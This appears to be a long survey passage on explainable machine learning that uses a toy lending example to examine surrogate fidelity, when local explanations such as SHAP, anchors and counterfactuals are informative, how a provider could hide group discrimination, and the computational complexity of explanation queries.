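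*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) extends this kind of argument to systems with random outputs, such as language models, which Bressan and colleagues don't directly cover. Suzuki and Wang prove that if the correct outputs are complex enough, a system that performs well can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. They conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. That seems right for explanations of a language model's whole behaviour, but their result doesn't rule out accurate explanations of parts of it.

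### Finding the tree, and real networks

Bressan and colleagues prove that good trees exist, but they don't address how to find them or how many queries this takes. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, show that finding them is hard in general. Their learner can query the function at any input, as a surrogate's designer can, and must return a decision tree. The problem stays hard even if the tree is allowed a constant error. But when inputs are uniformly distributed, an earlier algorithm finds such trees in almost polynomial time, so the difficulty depends heavily on the distribution.

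Requiring a readable form can itself make an accurate rule hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules made of three "and" clauses joined by "or". Finding an accurate rule of this form is believed to be intractable. The problem becomes tractable if the learner may instead return a long list of three-part "or" conditions that must all hold, but such a list is harder to read.

It is also unclear what the three possibilities mean for real networks. Strictly speaking, a tree of constant depth can match any classifier with finitely many possible inputs, if the tests can tell those inputs apart. For an image of 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, a tree can identify every pixel's value with 784 × 8 = 6,272 tests and then return the stored output. Nobody could use such a tree, so the size of the constant matters in practice, and the theorem does not give that size for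 any real network.

Existing fidelity figures, such as Craven and Shavlik's, don't establish when a small surrogate can match a black box, because each describes a single input distribution. A more informative experiment would concentrate inputs near a network's decision boundary and measure the fidelity of trees of fixed depth. If fidelity fell towards 50%, as it does for the sum rule, shallow trees would be a poor choice for explaining that network's borderline decisions.

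## What does an explanation of each form reveal about the black box?

When the bank approves the applicant at (0.8, 0.6) and gives her an explanation, she may want to use it to work out whether she would still get the loan next year, or whether her brother would get one. Whether she can depends on how much the explanation narrows down the bank's policy. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure this.

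### Informative explanations

The analysis starts with a set *F* of functions that the black box might be, given what the recipient already knows. If she knows that the bank uses a decision tree of depth 3, *F* is fairly small. If she knows only that the black box is some differentiable function (one that has a slope everywhere), *F* is huge. The functions in *F* that give her the same output as the black box form the set *F*-predict. Those that also give her the same explanation form the smaller set *F*-explain.

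An explanation is trivial if the two sets are equal. "The bank approved you because the bank approved you" is perfectly faithful but trivial, and so is any reason the bank makes up without looking at the black box.

An explanation can exclude a few functions without being useful. The gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient of zero excludes only the trees with a threshold at exactly the applicant's income or savings. For any given sample of other people, shifting that threshold slightly produces a tree that the explanation allows and that makes the same decisions about them. Günther and colleagues therefore require *F*-explain to have a lower Rademacher complexity than *F*-predict.

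Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw *n* inputs, label each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and pick the function in the set that fits these labels best. Its score is the average of label times output. The complexity is the average score over many repetitions:

*R*ₙ(*F*) = E[max over *f* in *F* of (1/*n*) × Σ *σ*ᵢ*f*(*x*ᵢ)]

Here the *σ*ᵢ are the coin-toss labels. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because there may be no single best function.) For outputs between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 if the set can fit any labels and 0 if it contains only one function.

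Suppose the applicant knows that the bank uses one of the three lending rules. Her approval excludes the exactly-one rule. The sum rule and the both rule disagree on a quarter of applicants. These are the only applicants for whom she can always pick a rule that fits a random label, so the complexity for *n* = 1 is 1/4. If the bank tells her that the nearest refused applicant is just below (0.8, 0.5), only the both rule is still possible and the complexity falls to 0.

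### Results for each form

The results depend on whether an anchor is perfect and whether a counterfactual is strong or weak. An anchor is perfect if its precision is exactly 100%. A counterfactual is strong if no other input with a different output is closer to the input being explained, while a weak counterfactual can be any input with a different output. Practical algorithms usually return weak counterfactuals.

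| Explanation | Uninformative if the black box could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient and curvature have known limits |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a known limit |
| Imperfect anchor | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a known limit |
| Perfect anchor | – | It covers a positive share of inputs, even for trees of any depth |
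| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any differentiable function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the function is Lipschitz continuous and the recipient gets the counterfactual's score |
| Strong counterfactual | – | Always, even for trees of any depth and all differentiable functions |

The results for trees of limited depth also require a large enough *n*.

The limit on curvature determines how far a gradient remains valid. If the gradient changes by at most *β* per unit of distance, then a prediction based on it is off by at most *β*/2 times the squared distance moved. Suppose the applicant's score is 0.4, its gradient is 1 for both features, and *β* is 1. If her income and savings each fall by 0.1, her new score must be between 0.19 and 0.21. Without a limit on curvature, the gradient gives no such range, even if its size is limited.

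Gradients can also be uninformative when the black box is almost linear. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000 × income) to the sum rule's score changes the score by at most 0.001, but makes its slope in income vary between −9 and 11. A linear surrogate fitted over a wide neighbourhood would still give income a weight of about 1.

Lipschitz continuity limits how fast the output can change. If a refused counterfactual has a score of −0.3 and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the bank also refuses everyone within 0.15 of it. The label "refused" alone wouldn't give this radius.

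### Why SHAP values can miss almost everything

SHAP values depend on much more of the input space than a gradient does, so they might seem harder to mislead with. With two features, the applicant's SHAP values depend on four numbers: the output for her, the average output at her income, the average output at her savings, and the overall average output. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, these are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 under the sum rule, so the SHAP value is 0.35 for income and 0.15 for savings.

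Everyone with exactly her income or exactly her savings lies on one of two lines through the square. A second bank could make the same decisions as the first within strips 0.01 wide around these lines, yet reverse about 97% of all decisions and keep the same approval rate. Both banks would give her the same SHAP values.

The proof uses the same idea. In a random sample, nobody has exactly her income or savings, so a tree of unlimited depth can put a tiny leaf around each person, give that person any label, and adjust its output elsewhere to restore the overall average. *F*-explain can therefore fit random labels as well as *F*-predict can. Günther and colleagues prove the same result for sums of one-feature trees, so the problem doesn't come only from interactions between features.

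### Why perfect rules are different

The box where income and savings are both at least 0.5 covers a quarter of applicants. If it is a perfect anchor for approval, no function in *F*-explain can refuse anyone inside it. When labels are random, an average of one in eight applicants is inside the box and labelled "refuse". For these applicants, the best a permitted function can do is output a score just above zero, which adds almost nothing to the fit. The complexity for trees of any depth therefore falls from 1 to 7/8.

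At 99.9% precision, the complexity returns to 1, because a deep tree can put every "refuse" label in the sample in a tiny leaf and still approve 99.9% of the anchor's box. Anchors usually target 95% precision, so they count as uninformative unless the recipient knows something else about the black box.

### What a worst-case result implies for a trained model

This sudden change between 99.9% and 100% is a reason not to equate "uninformative" with "useless". If a rule's precision is 99.9%, the bank approves 999 out of 1,000 random applicants who satisfy it, whatever function the bank uses. Rademacher complexity doesn't capture this because it lets us pick the function after seeing the sample, whereas a real bank sets its policy before the applicants arrive.

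SHAP values also reveal something in the worst case. Under the sum rule, the applicant can subtract their total, 0.5, from her own output of 1 and learn that the bank approves half of all applicants. She can't tell from them how the bank would decide for any particular other person, but Günther and colleagues go too far in concluding that, without further assumptions, recipients can't deduce "any tangible information" from current local explanations.

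By the same reasoning, a surrogate with 99% fidelity is uninformative by this definition if the black box could be a tree of any depth. It still correctly predicts 99% of the black box's decisions on the inputs used to measure fidelity, but no individual prediction is guaranteed to be correct.

Trained models also aren't arbitrary functions. Günther and colleagues cite image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature, and gradients should be more useful for these. But a customer usually can't check the curvature of a bank's model, so an explanation that is informative to the developer may not be informative to her. The positive results are also weak, because even a tiny drop in complexity counts as informative. Nobody has established how low the curvature must be for a gradient to be useful in practice.

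Attributions can be misleading even for simple black boxes. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that LIME and local Shapley values don't reliably detect locally important features, even with exact computation and independent features. This problem occurs at (0.8, 0.1) under the both rule. No income would get the loan there, but LIME still gives income weight, and income's exact SHAP value is +0.125.

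### Attaching a region to an explanation

A provider can state where an explanation holds instead of assuming that the black box is simple. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative for functions with limited gradients if the provider also guarantees that the gradient changes slowly within a given radius of the input.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to loans. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an account balance of $4,000 and advises her to raise it to $14,000. If she plans to save the money over two years, she is assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that a balance above $14,000 would also be fine, but the counterfactual alone guarantees neither.

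Their proposed explanation card would state such conditions. In an example based on German credit data, the card's advice to an applicant is to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. More savings are fine, but the advice holds only if she doesn't open a checking account, and changing jobs may alter the decision. The black box in this example is a decision tree, so the provider can read the conditions from its leaves. For a neural network, the provider would have to prove that the output stays the same throughout the region the conditions describe, because testing a sample of points can't rule out exceptions.

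### Equally faithful surrogates can use different features

Fidelity doesn't determine which features a surrogate uses. "Approve if income is at least 0.5" and "approve if savings are at least 0.5" each match the sum rule on 75% of applicants. They share no features and disagree with each other on half of all applicants. In general, when there are only two outputs, two surrogates with fidelity *p* can disagree on up to 2(1 − *p*) of inputs, or 10% at 95% fidelity.

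Correlated features make it harder to notice that a surrogate relies on a different feature from the black box. Suppose one surrogate of a bank's model uses income and another uses savings. If every real applicant's savings equalled their income, the two surrogates would always agree on real applicants, and a fidelity test on those applicants could not show which feature the bank used. The designer would have to invent applicants with high income and low savings and query the black box on them.

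Researchers call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* describes an example from pretrial release. On data about 165,000 defendants, simple rules that used only age and previous failures to appear in court performed about as well as random forests trained on 64 features. Someone who read the rules as an explanation of a forest might wrongly conclude that the forest ignored the other 62 features.

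### When explanation methods disagree

The same problem arises when people use several explanation methods on one prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at for-profit companies in the United States. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree.

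The data scientists mostly ignored differences in the raw numbers, because methods use different scales. They cared more about whether two explanations listed the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. If one explanation lists income, savings and age, and another lists income, job and savings, their feature agreement is 2/3. Their rank agreement is 1/3, because it also requires shared features to be in the same position, and only income is.

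These scores need a baseline. If a model has seven features, any two top-five lists share at least three of them, so feature agreement can't fall below 60%, and random lists would average 71%.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four data sets and found that the methods often disagreed. They showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

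Some disagreement between methods is legitimate because they measure different things. For the applicant at (0.8, 0.6) under the both rule, SHAP gives income and savings 0.375 each, while a linear surrogate fitted within 0.2 of her gives all the weight to savings. Both are correct, because SHAP compares her with the whole population and the surrogate describes small changes to her own figures. The study suggests that practitioners often don't choose between methods based on this difference.

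### Choosing a surrogate that hides a feature

If several explanations are defensible, a provider can choose the one that suits it. Suppose a bank requires income plus savings of at least 1 from most applicants but at least 1.2 from a minority group. The group makes up a tenth of applicants and has the same spread of income and savings as everyone else. The bank publishes the surrogate "approve if income plus savings is at least 1".

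This surrogate is wrong only about minority applicants whose total is between 1 and 1.2. These applicants make up 18% of the minority but only 1.8% of all applicants, so overall fidelity is high, at 98.2%. The surrogate contains no reference to minority status, but the bank refuses 36% of the minority applicants whom the surrogate approves. Reporting fidelity for each group would expose the problem, since it is 82% for the minority and 100% for everyone else.

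Individual explanations can also hide the effect of group membership. A minority applicant at (0.75, 0.35) would get the loan if her savings rose to 0.45. She would also get it with her current savings if she weren't in the minority. Both counterfactuals are true, and the bank can choose to give her only the first.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations added after training are unsuitable when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. The lending example supports this, at least when the provider alone chooses the explanation.

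Outside auditors or groups of users could help check explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive and looking for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes. The size of the region an explanation covers matters. If a bank says it approves everyone in a box containing one in 1,000 applicants, an auditor who samples applicants at random needs about 1,000 to find one whose decision tests the claim.

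Among 1,000 random applicants, about 18 would receive decisions that contradict the published surrogate. The bank could dismiss the mismatches as the 1.8% error it had already admitted, so the auditor would have to notice that all of these applicants belonged to the minority.

### Can a false surrogate give understanding?

Páez defends simple surrogates by comparing them with toy models in science, which are extremely simplified and often literally false. The ideal gas model treats molecules as infinitely small and assumes they never collide, but it helps people understand how gases behave. Some philosophers conclude that a model only needs to be "true enough" for its purpose.

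The simplifications in surrogates differ somewhat from those in scientific models. Scientists hope to remove some simplifications once they have better methods, but a surrogate without its simplifications would be the black box itself. Other scientific models leave out only causes that make no difference. Páez argues that we can't say this of surrogates, because equally accurate ones may use different features.

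He therefore values a surrogate for what it enables people to do. In his view, people understand a black box if they can use it successfully and correctly infer what would happen if its inputs were different. He requires the surrogate to approximate the black box reasonably well, and user studies to show that people can interpret it. As an example, he cites a decision tree extracted from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. In a user study, people answered more questions about risky groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules.

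It seems right to judge a surrogate by what people can do with it, but fidelity is a poor guide to this. Take two surrogates for the sum rule, "approve if income is at least 0.5" and "approve if income and savings are both at least 0.5", each with 75% fidelity. Suppose people whom the bank refuses use one of these surrogates and make the smallest change that would get them approved under it.

| Result for people the bank refuses | Income only | Both at least 0.5 |
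|---|---|---|
| The advice works | 25% | 100% |
| The advice fails | 50% | 0% |
| No advice, because the surrogate wrongly approves them | 25% | 0% |

The second surrogate supports Páez's argument. It is wrong for a quarter of applicants, and its advice is often stricter than necessary, but anyone who follows that advice gets the loan. The first surrogate is just as faithful and easier to read, but its advice usually fails. User studies would therefore need to check people's what-if answers against the black box, because checking them against the surrogate would show only whether people can read the surrogate.

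How good the approximation must be also depends on the question. The surrogate that hides the minority group has 98.2% fidelity and is one line long, so it could easily meet both of Páez's conditions. But if an inspector used it to check whether belonging to the other group would change the decision on an applicant, the answer would always be no. That is wrong for the 18% of applicants whose income and savings total between 1 and 1.2.

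## Which explanations can be computed efficiently from each class?

An inspector can check whether belonging to another group would change a decision by running the surrogate twice and comparing the outputs. Other questions take far more work. To confirm that an applicant's job and savings guarantee approval, a program has to rule out a refusal for every combination of her other features. With 50 other yes/no features, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, which is too many to try one by one, but the surrogate's structure may let the program find the answer without trying them all.

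Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare classes of models by the shortcuts they allow. An explanation query is a precise question about a model and an input. One class ranks above another for a given query if the query is provably easier to answer, under standard assumptions. All features and outputs are yes/no, and there are four queries:

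- **Smallest change:** can altering at most *k* features change the output?
- **Checking a reason:** do these features, at their present values, guarantee the output?
- **Smallest reason:** is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* features?
- **Counting completions:** with some features fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval?

As with nearest-neighbour classifiers, a query counts as easy if an algorithm can answer it in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A counting problem is to find how many solutions exist, which can be hard even when finding one is easy.

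### No class is easiest for every query

| Query | Decision diagrams, including trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Checking a reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The decision diagrams here are like trees whose branches can rejoin, but no path may test the same feature twice. NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose solutions are quick to check. For coNP-complete problems, the "no" answers are quick to check instead. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, and would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly. #P-complete problems are the hardest in a large family of counting problems.

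Finding the smallest reason is easier with linear classifiers than with trees, but counting is easier with trees. Neural networks are never easier to query than either. This is a computational argument for fitting a surrogate, because a query that is intractable on the network may be quick on the surrogate, although the answer then describes the surrogate, not the network.

Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their ranking is the right definition of interpretability. A linear formula with 10,000 weights is too long for anyone to read, yet two of the queries people care about most can be answered efficiently from it.

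### Sorting the weights of a linear classifier

Suppose a bank gives 5 points for a job, 3 for a guarantor and 2 for savings, subtracts 4 for a missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 4 points. An applicant has a job, a guarantor, savings and no missed payments, so she has 10 points. An algorithm can find her smallest sufficient reason by first ranking her features by how much each helps her: job (5), clean payment record (4), guarantor (3), savings (2). It then fixes them in that order and tracks the worst total she could have if the other features were unknown.

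1. With nothing fixed, the worst case is a missed payment and nothing in her favour, for −4 points.
2. Fixing her job raises the worst case to 1.
3. Fixing her clean record as well raises it to 5, which is enough.

Her job and clean record therefore guarantee approval. No single feature could, since even the job, which helps most, isn't enough alone. The method works because fixing a feature raises the worst case by the same amount no matter which other features are fixed.

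Dropping features one at a time, starting with the job, would leave her guarantor, savings and clean record, which together form a minimal reason but not the smallest one.

The same ranking gives the smallest change that would lose her the loan. Losing her job would leave her with 5 points, which is still enough, and no other single change would take away more points. Losing her job and missing a payment would leave her with 1 point, which is too few, so the smallest change alters two features.

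The ranking doesn't help with counting. The bank approves 7 of the 16 possible applicants, which a program can find by checking all 16. With many features and arbitrary weights, the problem is as hard as counting the sets of items that fit in a knapsack. But Barceló and colleagues show that counting is fast if the weights are small whole numbers, because a program can go through the features and tally how many combinations reach each total. Good approximations can be computed quickly for any weights. The #P-complete entry for linear classifiers is therefore less of a problem than it looks, especially for points formulas like this one.

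### Why sorting fails for trees

A set of feature values is a reason for a decision tree's output if every leaf consistent with those values has that output. This is easy to check by removing the branches that contradict the values and comparing the leaves that remain. Dropping unneeded features one at a time therefore quickly finds a minimal reason, which is one that stops being a reason if any feature is removed. Only the reason with the fewest features is hard to find.

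The proof can be stated in terms of a bank that asks for documents in a fixed order. If none are missing, the bank approves. At the first missing document, it looks for an accepted substitute among the later ones, approves if it finds one, and refuses otherwise. A fairly small tree can represent this policy.

For an applicant who has handed in everything, a set of documents guarantees approval if every document outside the set has a substitute inside it. Finding the smallest such set is a version of the dominating-set problem, which is NP-complete. Two documents may each substitute for the same third one, so the value of adding a document depends on which others are already in the set, and no fixed ranking of documents can account for this.

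*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) examines which properties of an explanation problem make it hard to compute. For trees, the length of the reason matters a great deal. A program can look for a reason of *k* features by trying every set of that size, but the work grows steeply with *k*. With 50 features, there are 19,600 sets of three and over 10 billion sets of ten. A fundamentally better method probably doesn't exist.

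The hardness of finding a shortest reason matters for trees that are too deep to read, but not for readable surrogates. A tree of depth 5 tests at most 31 features, and the path to a leaf already gives a reason with at most five. To look for a shorter reason, a program has to check at most 36,457 sets of at most four features, which is trivial.

### Rule sets are harder than trees

Ordyniak and colleagues find that rules are harder to explain than trees, although rules look at least as easy. They study decision sets, where every rule gives the same output and cases that match no rule get a default output, and decision lists, where the first rule that applies determines the output. A CFIRE surrogate that follows its most accurate applicable rule works like a decision list.

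For a single tree, even the minimal reason and the minimal change can be computed in polynomial time. For rule sets and rule lists, both are hard to compute, even if every rule is short. Consider two rules, "approve if she has a job and savings" and "approve if she has a job and no savings". Together they approve everyone with a job, though neither rule does so alone. With hundreds of overlapping rules, it is hard to check whether they jointly cover everyone with a job. This check is easy for a tree because its leaves never overlap and leave no gaps.

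The definition of a decision set also makes the difficulty depend on which output the applicant got. If the bank has approval rules and refuses by default, the smallest change that would reverse the decision is easier to find for refused applicants, who are the most likely to ask for an explanation. A refused applicant can count her unmet conditions for each rule, and the rule with the fewest gives her smallest change. An approved applicant may satisfy many rules, and to find her smallest change a program has to break all of them at once without triggering others.

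Explanations can also be computed efficiently from a short rule set. Ordyniak and colleagues show that this holds even for the smallest reasons and changes, because the running time grows very quickly with the number of rules but not with the number of features. CFIRE's surrogate for the home-equity data had about 14 rules.

### Combining simple models

A designer who finds one tree too inaccurate might let several trees vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that for large ensembles of trees or of linear classifiers, all four queries are exactly as hard as they are for neural networks. The queries stay hard even if each model in the ensemble has a small constant size. This should also apply to RuleFit when its score is turned into a decision, because its formula is a weighted vote of small rules.

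Reducing the number of models does help if they are trees, because a program can then go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 20 leaves each have at most 8,000 combinations, but a hundred such trees have about 10¹³⁰. Several kinds of explanation therefore take polynomial time with a few trees, though the smallest-reason problem is NP-complete even for one tree.

With linear classifiers, by contrast, two are enough to make the queries hard. Suppose approval needs both votes, and one classifier requires a total of at least *T* points while the other requires at most *T*. Together they approve only people with exactly *T* points. Deciding whether such a person could exist means deciding whether some of the weights add up to exactly *T*, which is NP-complete. As with counting, this example is hard only if the weights have many digits.

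Bassan and colleagues also cover Shapley values, assuming independent features. Computing them takes polynomial time for one tree but is #P-complete for one linear classifier, even though linear surrogates are the usual source of feature attributions. The difficulty comes from the cutoff that turns a score into a decision. For the score, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Likewise, if an ensemble adds up its trees' scores, the Shapley values for the total are the sums of those for each tree. A provider can avoid the hard problem by explaining the score, but then the attributions don't describe the effect of the cutoff.

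### Restricting queries to realistic inputs

These queries cover every combination of features, including applicants who could never exist. Excluding impossible applicants can shorten a reason. If nobody with a job ever missed a payment, having a job would alone guarantee approval under the points formula, because the lowest possible score would be 5 points.

However, the restriction can make explanations harder to compute. If the realistic applicants are given as a list, a program can easily check a reason by going through the list. But the smallest reason is now the smallest set of features that includes at least one difference between the applicant and each listed person with the other output. Finding this set is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard even for a bank that requires every feature to be in order. That policy is linear, so the sorting method no longer works.

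If logical constraints define which applicants are realistic, those constraints alone can make it hard to check a reason, even for the simplest surrogate. Suppose a surrogate has a single test, "approve if the applicant has a job". It approves every realistic applicant exactly when the constraints rule out everyone without a job, and checking that can be as hard as any problem in NP if the constraints are complicated.

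### ExplAIner, a language for explanation queries

So far, each query has needed its own algorithm. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, propose a language in which users write the question as a logical formula and a general procedure answers it, as in a database. The formulas are about partial descriptions of an input, where some features have values and others are blank. There are four basic statements:

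- *x* ⊆ *y* means that *y* contains every value filled in in *x*, and possibly more.
- *x* ≼ *y* means that *x* has no more features filled in than *y*.
- AllPos(*x*) means that the model approves everyone who fits *x*.
- AllNeg(*x*) means that it refuses everyone who fits *x*.

If Full(*x*) means that *x* has no blanks, then *y* is a sufficient reason for the output on *x*, though not necessarily a minimal one, when

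Reason(*x*, *y*) = Full(*x*) ∧ *y* ⊆ *x* ∧ (AllPos(*x*) → AllPos(*y*)) ∧ (AllNeg(*x*) → AllNeg(*y*)).

It is a smallest reason if, in addition, no *z* with fewer features filled in is a reason:

Reason(*x*, *y*) ∧ ∀*z* [*z* ≺ *y* → ¬Reason(*x*, *z*)].

Replacing ≺ with ⊂, the strict form of ⊆, gives minimal reasons instead. An earlier language, FOIL, had no way to compare sizes, and Arenas and colleagues prove it can't express the smallest reason even for trees. Some FOIL queries are also far too hard to evaluate. ExplAIner therefore adds the size comparison but restricts how formulas may alternate between "for all" and "there exists".

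The language also covers contrastive explanations (which are closely tied to sufficient reasons), the smallest change that alters the output, and the largest change that doesn't. The applicant with 10 points would still be approved if she lost both her guarantor and her savings, but any three changes would get her rejected. It also matters which two features change, because she would be rejected if she lost her job and missed a payment.

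Two other queries are about single features. A feature is necessary if it is in every sufficient reason, and relevant if it is in at least one minimal sufficient reason. All four of her features are relevant, but none is necessary. Even her job is not necessary, because her guarantor, savings and clean record are enough without it.

### Checking an answer and finding one

For a given query, a program can check a proposed answer with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true, if AllPos and AllNeg each take polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues show that this condition holds for trees and for several richer kinds of logical circuit. It also holds for linear classifiers, where the worst-case total is enough to decide both AllPos and AllNeg, but it doesn't hold for neural networks.

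Rule sets are in between. If the bank approves anyone who satisfies at least one rule, AllNeg is easy, because it only requires checking that every rule conflicts with the description. AllPos is hard, for the reason given above. Queries that don't need AllPos, such as the smallest change, still meet the condition.

Finding an answer can be harder than checking one. In one query about trees from Arenas and colleagues, the task is essentially to choose values for some features so that, whatever values a second group takes, some setting of the remaining features leads to approval. Unless a widely held conjecture is false, no program can find such values with a polynomial number of solver calls.

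They therefore define a smaller language, Opt-FOIL, for queries about the best answer under some order, such as the reason with the fewest features. The user can choose the order, which could, for example, ignore gender when comparing reasons. A program finds any valid answer, uses the solver to look for a better one, and repeats until there is none. It can build each answer one feature at a time, with at most two solver calls per feature. If there are 50 features and the query is for a smallest reason, each improvement removes at least one feature, so about 5,000 calls are always enough.

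### Solvers in practice

Five thousand calls to a solver are practical only if each call is quick, and in the worst case a single call could take exponentially long. Arenas and colleagues reply that the tree-based models people want to explain are often of moderate size, and they cite earlier work that used SAT solvers to compute explanations for these models. Their reply is plausible, but their own results are theorems, which don't establish how long any particular query takes.

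The nearest-neighbour experiments by Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues give more direct support, since their solvers handled hard queries with hundreds of features in under two minutes. Surrogates small enough to read should be easier still. The risk is greater for large rule sets and ensembles, where checking a single reason is already hard.

Every answer that Opt-FOIL's method finds along the way is a valid sufficient reason, so a program that runs out of time still gives the applicant a correct explanation of the surrogate's output, though perhaps a longer one than necessary.

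## Which conversions between forms of explanation are exact, and which lose information?

An applicant who receives a sufficient reason may want a counterfactual instead. Whether a program can give her one depends mainly on its access to the surrogate. If it has the whole surrogate, it can run the surrogate on any input and, in principle, work out any fact about it, in any form. If it has only the explanation, it can derive only what follows from that explanation. In either case, the program must query the black box again to get new facts about it.

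For example, a counterfactual taken from the box "income and savings both at least 0.5" can be true of the surrogate but false of the sum rule. If the savings of the applicant at (0.8, 0.6) fell to 0.45, the surrogate would refuse her but the bank wouldn't. One query to the black box would reveal this error, because a counterfactual is a claim about one input. A sufficient reason is a claim about every input that shares certain values, so a single query can refute it but can't confirm it.

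A finished explanation can be converted exactly into another if any two models that share the first explanation must also share the second. If two models share the first but differ in the second, the first doesn't contain enough information to determine the second.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) that the complete list of sufficient reasons for an output determines the complete list of contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The sufficient reasons are the minimal sets of features that share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and the same is true with the two kinds of explanation swapped.

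Take the points formula again, with 5 points for a job, 3 for a guarantor, 2 for savings, minus 4 for a missed payment, and approval at 4 points. The applicant with everything in her favour has three sufficient reasons:

- her job and clean payment record
- her job and guarantor
- her guarantor, savings and clean record

To lose the loan, she would have to lose at least one feature from each reason. The minimal sets of features she could lose are job and record, job and guarantor, job and savings, and record and guarantor. These four sets are her contrastive explanations, and anyone could work them out from the three reasons without knowing the points.

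Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Suppose a pair had no feature in common. Changing the features in the contrastive explanation could then alter the output while every feature in the sufficient reason kept its value, which contradicts the definition of a sufficient reason.

Now suppose a set of features hits every contrastive explanation, but fixing its values doesn't guarantee the output. Then some other input agrees with the applicant on those features and gets a different output. The features on which the two inputs differ include a contrastive explanation that the set doesn't hit, which is again a contradiction. The sets that guarantee the output are therefore exactly those that hit every contrastive explanation, and the minimal ones are the sufficient reasons. The same kind of argument shows that the contrastive explanations are the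 minimal sets that hit every sufficient reason. Ignatiev and colleagues derive the theorem from Reiter's 1987 result on fault diagnosis.

Converting contrastive explanations into sufficient reasons requires a complete list of the contrastive explanations. From a single one, such as job and savings, we can infer only that every sufficient reason includes at least one of those two features. If a contrastive explanation has just one feature, every sufficient reason includes that feature.

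An exact conversion also requires the question to be "why not any other output?" Suppose a bank can approve an application, refuse it or send it for manual review. A list of the changes that would turn a refusal into an approval doesn't determine the reasons for the refusal, because keeping a set of features fixed may rule out approval but still allow manual review.

A complete list of explanations may be too long to read. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every sufficient reason and every contrastive explanation for predictions by models with 50 small trees per class. Each prediction had on average 1.8 sufficient reasons and 2.0 contrastive explanations on Lending Club loan data, but 59.2 and 66.8 on German credit data.

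### Three banks with the same reasons

Both kinds of explanation contain sets of features, with no weights or thresholds, so they give very little information about the applicant at (0.8, 0.6). Under the sum rule and the both rule, neither figure alone guarantees approval, because the bank would refuse her if the other fell to zero. Under the exactly-one rule, the bank refuses her but would approve her if either figure fell below 0.5.

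Under all three rules, her only sufficient reason is {income, savings}, and her contrastive explanations are {income} and {savings}. Because three different policies produce the same sets, no procedure can recover weights or thresholds from those sets. For example, the sets don't show that her savings could fall to 0.2 under the sum rule but only to 0.5 under the both rule.

### Building rules from counterfactuals

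A counterfactual contains more than a contrastive explanation because it includes the new values. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, use those values to build rules that explain refusals. Each condition in a rule requires some feature to be at least, or at most, the applicant's own value. A rule that guarantees refusal can't apply to anyone the bank approves, so for every counterfactual it must contain a condition that the counterfactual violates. This leads to a procedure:

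1. Start with an empty rule.
2. Ask a counterfactual generator for approved inputs that satisfy the rule.
3. If it finds none, accept the rule.
4. Otherwise, list the conditions that each counterfactual violates. Add a minimal set of conditions that includes at least one from each list, and return to step 2.

In their example, a bank refuses a 50-year-old customer with four accounts, an income of 500 and debts of 10,000. The candidate rule is "aged at most 50, with at least four accounts". The generator finds two approved inputs that satisfy it, one with five accounts and an income of 900, the other with an income of 600 and debts of 2,000. Adding the condition "income at most 500" excludes both. Adding "at most four accounts" and "debts of at least 10,000" would also exclude them, but the rule would be longer.

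Geng and colleagues compared two versions of this method, one using a genetic search and the other a greedy search, with Anchors and with a method that checks rules only against recorded data. When the black box was a rule of two to eight conditions, both versions always recovered it exactly. When the rule had six conditions, only 7.8% of the rules from Anchors and 1.3% of those from the data-only method held for every possible input.

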